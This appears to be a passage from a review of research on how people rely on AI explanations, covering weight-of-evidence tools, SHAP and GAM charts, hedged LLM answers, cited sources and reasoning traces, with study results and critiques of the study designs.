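weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Bayes' rule then gives:

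log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have flu, and that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 20% of the others. Before the doctor takes a patient's temperature, the odds of flu are 1 to 9, and their natural logarithm is −2.20. A fever has a weight of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Adding the two gives −0.81, which is a probability of 31%. Although fever is substantial evidence of flu, this patient probably doesn't have it, because flu was unlikely to begin with. If the patient also has a cough, and coughs are three times as common among feverish patients with flu as among those without it, the doctor adds log 3 = 1.10. The total rises to 0.29 and the probability to 57%.

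People often neglect the starting probability, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy. LIME and SHAP focus on the final probability, which combines the starting probability with the evidence, while weight of evidence keeps them separate.

When a model chooses among many categories, the method rules them out in stages. In their user study, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a model that sorted news articles into six categories. It gave one article a 75% chance of belonging to "business", and the tool explained this in three steps:

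| Categories still possible | Categories ruled out | Log-odds before | Weight of evidence | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Business, social media | World | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Business | Social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The final log-odds correspond to probabilities of 88%, 98% and 87%, which multiply to give the model's 75%. The table also shows where the model's confidence was lowest. The evidence was strong against "world" but only weak for "business" over "social media", which the model had already rated less likely before processing the article.

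Ten machine learning practitioners tried the tool after a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Seven struggled with starting probabilities, and most ignored or misused them. Even so, participants correctly answered later questions in which those probabilities mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed them. Seven correctly used the step-by-step explanations to say why the model had rejected certain categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better.

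This suggests that practitioners can use the tool, but not that it is better than SHAP, because nobody in the user study tried another tool. The tutorial may also have added to the confusion. It gave the logarithm of 2 as about 0.30, the base-10 value, but its scale for judging the strength of evidence used natural logarithms, which would make it about 0.69.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis, which most models don't calculate. For the news articles, the researchers estimated these probabilities with a second model that treated the features as independent within each category. They had checked the accuracy of such estimates only on a classifier that made the same assumption, but the news model was a random forest, which doesn't make that assumption. Participants may therefore have correctly understood an explanation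 that described the model somewhat inaccurately.

### Data scientists without the tools

Everyone in the 2020 sessions had a tool, so the sessions couldn't show whether the tools helped or hindered. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without one. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, again with people falsely listed as 38 and a redundant education feature, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

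| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Interactive GAM tool | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Interactive SHAP tool | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People without a tool were significantly more accurate than every other group. The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough. People who had a chart picked the answer that looked right and moved on, while those without one read documentation and wrote code.

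The interactive tools in this experiment, from Microsoft and Google, took more effort to use than static charts and didn't improve accuracy. Several participants found them burdensome. Vaughan and Wallach had hoped that interaction would improve people's mental models, and participants in the weight-of-evidence study had asked for more of it. The earlier advantage of GAMs over SHAP did not reappear, although these questions tested knowledge of the data and model more than the ability to read a chart.

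Two features of the design may have exaggerated the harm. Each question included a wrong answer that the researchers had written to look right on the charts, which would mainly tempt people who had the charts. The group without tools could also open hints, at least one of which contained an explanation chart, and they opened about twice as many as the groups with static charts, so their better results might come partly from seeing a chart after thinking about the question, rather than from never seeing one.

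There is also evidence that the charts can help. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the missing-values task with workers on Mechanical Turk. Those who saw SHAP or GAM explanations consistently did better than those who saw LIME explanations or only the model's predictions. This is compatible with Kaur's result because Kaur's group without tools could examine the data for themselves, while the workers without explanations had only predictions. A chart may well be more useful than predictions alone but less useful than spending twenty minutes investigating the data.

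### Whether experience protects people

In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations (r = −0.17) and the model (r = −0.27) were reasonable. These correlations are weak by usual standards, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. Experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% in the model. The researchers hadn't preregistered these analyses, and for 197 people a correlation of −0.17 has a p-value of about 0.02, not below 0.01 as they report. Some participants were exceptions to the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in manipulated charts.

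In the 2024 experiment, experience did not make people less likely to settle for a good-enough answer, but those who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were a little less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked right on the chart.

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. Novices treated SHAP as the authority and organised their work around it. Experts started from their own hypotheses, consulted SHAP selectively and often dismissed it. In the 2020 study's terms, novices tended towards misuse and experts towards disuse. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two recognised that its charts had helped to reveal those faults.

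Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts were also young, since everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, and Naqvi and colleagues classified them mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test. The researchers had discarded a first round of recruits because most of those who scored high on this test turned out to know much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. They then recruited again through more trusted channels.

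## Measuring whether people rely on an AI system when they should

The data scientists in Kaur's studies could examine a model and its data, but most people who get an answer from an AI system can only decide whether to accept it. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Counting how often people agree with the system mixes good decisions with bad ones, so researchers have to measure agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

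Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets half of them right. The researchers then add explanations, and people accept more of its answers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 | 35 + 25 = 60 |
| With explanations | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

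People accept ten more of the AI system's answers, but their decisions are no better, because five of those answers are right and five are wrong.

The outcome also depends on how often the system is right. For yes-or-no questions:

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that people accept, and b is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If the same people used a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise the share of their decisions that are correct from 68% to 76%, even though people would still catch fewer of the system's mistakes than without explanations. Deviation and weight of advice, the measures from the apartment experiments, have the same limitation as agreement because on their own they measure how closely people follow a model, not whether they should.

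### Accuracy figures, feature weights and similar cases

Vaughan and Wallach's chapter cites early experiments on stated and observed accuracy from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The experiments measured how often laypeople changed their predictions to match a model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of a model's stated accuracy could change depending on the accuracy people observed. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

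People also have their own intuitions about a task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession an online biography described. Participants first made these judgments alone, then thought aloud while making them with predictions from a random forest. Some predictions came with feature weights from LIME, and others came with the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each.

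Participants overrode a prediction when they had a strong feeling about the answer, when they disagreed with the evidence in the explanation, or when they saw signs that the model was unreliable. When the explanations showed feature weights, participants were about as accurate as they had been alone at predicting incomes (60.6% against 61.1%) and slightly more accurate at predicting professions (64.4% against 60.0%). When the explanations showed similar cases, they were 71% accurate on both tasks, above the model's 62.5%.

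Similar cases could reveal the model's mistakes, because whenever the model had been wrong about both similar cases, its new prediction was wrong too. Feature weights gave no such clear sign of a mistake, and some participants said the highlighted words made them think less. Participants who had been right on their own and then saw a wrong prediction with feature weights kept the right answer only about 42% of the time.

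Chen and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory. They had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have misled people as much as the feature weights did. But several earlier studies they cite did include such a group, and found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance. The advantage of showing similar cases probably depends on the model, because they can warn people of a mistake only if the model's errors cluster among cases that look alike.

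### Hedged answers to medical questions

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sound equally fluent whether their answers are right or wrong. One possible remedy is for the system to express doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 404 people on Mechanical Turk, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked.

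Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers took these from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal language ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was the same.

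| Group | Agreed with the system | Correct answers | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more (from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones) than first-person hedges did (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

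The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and searching worked well for the group without AI. If people had no other source, random hedges might only have made them reject right and wrong answers alike.

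An exploratory analysis separated the system's right answers from its wrong ones. When the system was right, people who saw plain answers got 88.5% of questions correct, against 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% correct, against 64.7% for people without AI. By the formula above, the system would have to be right about three quarters of the time before access to it improved people's accuracy. The finding that people did better without AI therefore depends heavily on the system's error rate, which the researchers set at 50%. The effect of hedging probably depends less on Copilot, because the researchers wrote the hedges themselves.

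Microsoft Research now suggests such hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. One example in the guidance is "I am 60% confident that…", although the experiment didn't test numerical confidence.

In longer outputs, designers also have to choose which parts to mark as uncertain. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers flawed code from OpenAI's Codex model. The programmers finished faster when highlights marked the text that programmers were most likely to edit (8.6 minutes) than when highlights marked the text that the model had been least likely to generate (9.6 minutes). The second kind of highlight was no better than having none. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The useful highlights were based on other programmers' corrections to the same 2022 code, so a tool that had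 to predict edits to new code would probably do less well.

### Stated trust and behaviour

The medical experiment also shows why researchers can't rely on what people say about their trust. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less and were less keen to use it again, but their ratings of its ability and integrity hardly differed. Every group that saw AI answers tended to agree that they understood what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong. Yet when the system was wrong, those who saw plain answers got two thirds of the questions wrong.

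The gap between what participants reported and what they did was just as wide for sources. Participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link title gave the same answer.

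The group without AI never saw the system's answers but still gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time, so agreement is evidence of reliance only when researchers compare it between groups.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, unlike a SHAP chart or a GAM's curves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of these arguments in two stages.

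The researchers first watched 16 people, half of whom knew a lot about LLMs, answer three questions each with ChatGPT-4o in June 2024. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants agreed with it in nine of those, with slightly more confidence than when it was right (6.15 against 5.97 on a seven-point scale). Participants then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell.

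Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions influenced them. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after checking the sources. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

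In the second stage, a preregistered experiment, 308 people on the research platform Prolific each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three sources. For the explanations, they asked ChatGPT-4o to justify a right or a wrong answer. They got the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the sources but weren't supposed to do their own searches.

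The last column of this table applies the earlier formula to a system that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Theta's response | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Overall in the experiment | Overall if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
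| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. An earlier, smaller experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues had found the same. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though the increase for right answers wasn't significant by itself. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

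Sources alone did best in the experiment, but an explanation with sources would do better if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. A designer who wants to prevent rare but serious mistakes might still prefer sources alone. Real users might also check a more accurate system's answers less, an effect the calculation doesn't include. The questions were also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that most people in a pilot had got wrong. When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants accepted it more often if it was wrong than if it was right.

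Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people got 37.0% of questions right if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. Careful people may have clicked more, so the difference doesn't show how much clicking itself helped. The sources were all real and mostly accurate. People would probably benefit less from a system that invented sources or cited irrelevant ones.

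Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People usually missed or ignored the contradictions, accepting 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. This finding probably depends on the model more than any of the others do, because a newer LLM that contradicts itself less would give people fewer clues when it is wrong.

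### A test of false trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation in an experiment at Arizona State University. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged an AI's answers to eight problems in the style of India's engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Unlike the apartment study, this one paid people extra for each correct judgment.

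The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, an argument by DeepSeek V3 for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
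|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their data support this only weakly for one-sided arguments and not at all for traces, which did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

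Showing people arguments for and against the answer looks promising because they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop in accepting them is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance. The results for traces may depend on DeepSeek R1, since other models' traces may be easier or harder to follow, and many commercial systems show users only a summary.

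The helpfulness ratings are another reason to be cautious about people's stated opinions. People thought the one-sided argument best explained how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Similarly, nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues observed thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly faithful to how it worked. Three who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected this idea.

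### Checking answers in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines reliance outside experiments, in which participants know they are being studied. It analyses 489,283 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared or agreed to release. A language model classified each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges in which they responded to a checkable claim or recommendation.

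The sources that helped people in the Theta experiment were rare in these records. About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The software that detected such appeals often made mistakes, and correcting for its false alarms would lower the 32% to about 21%. Some sources that users may have seen are also missing from the released records.

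Hedging was only weakly associated with users' reactions. Relative to accepting an answer, users were about 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it if it expressed uncertainty. In conversations about technical help, they were more likely to check hedged answers but less likely to challenge them. These results are compatible with the medical experiment, where hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to search elsewhere. Biswas and Lin couldn't see such searches or whether users opened links, so they may have counted users as accepting an answer who had looked it up before replying. They also didn't know which answers were right.
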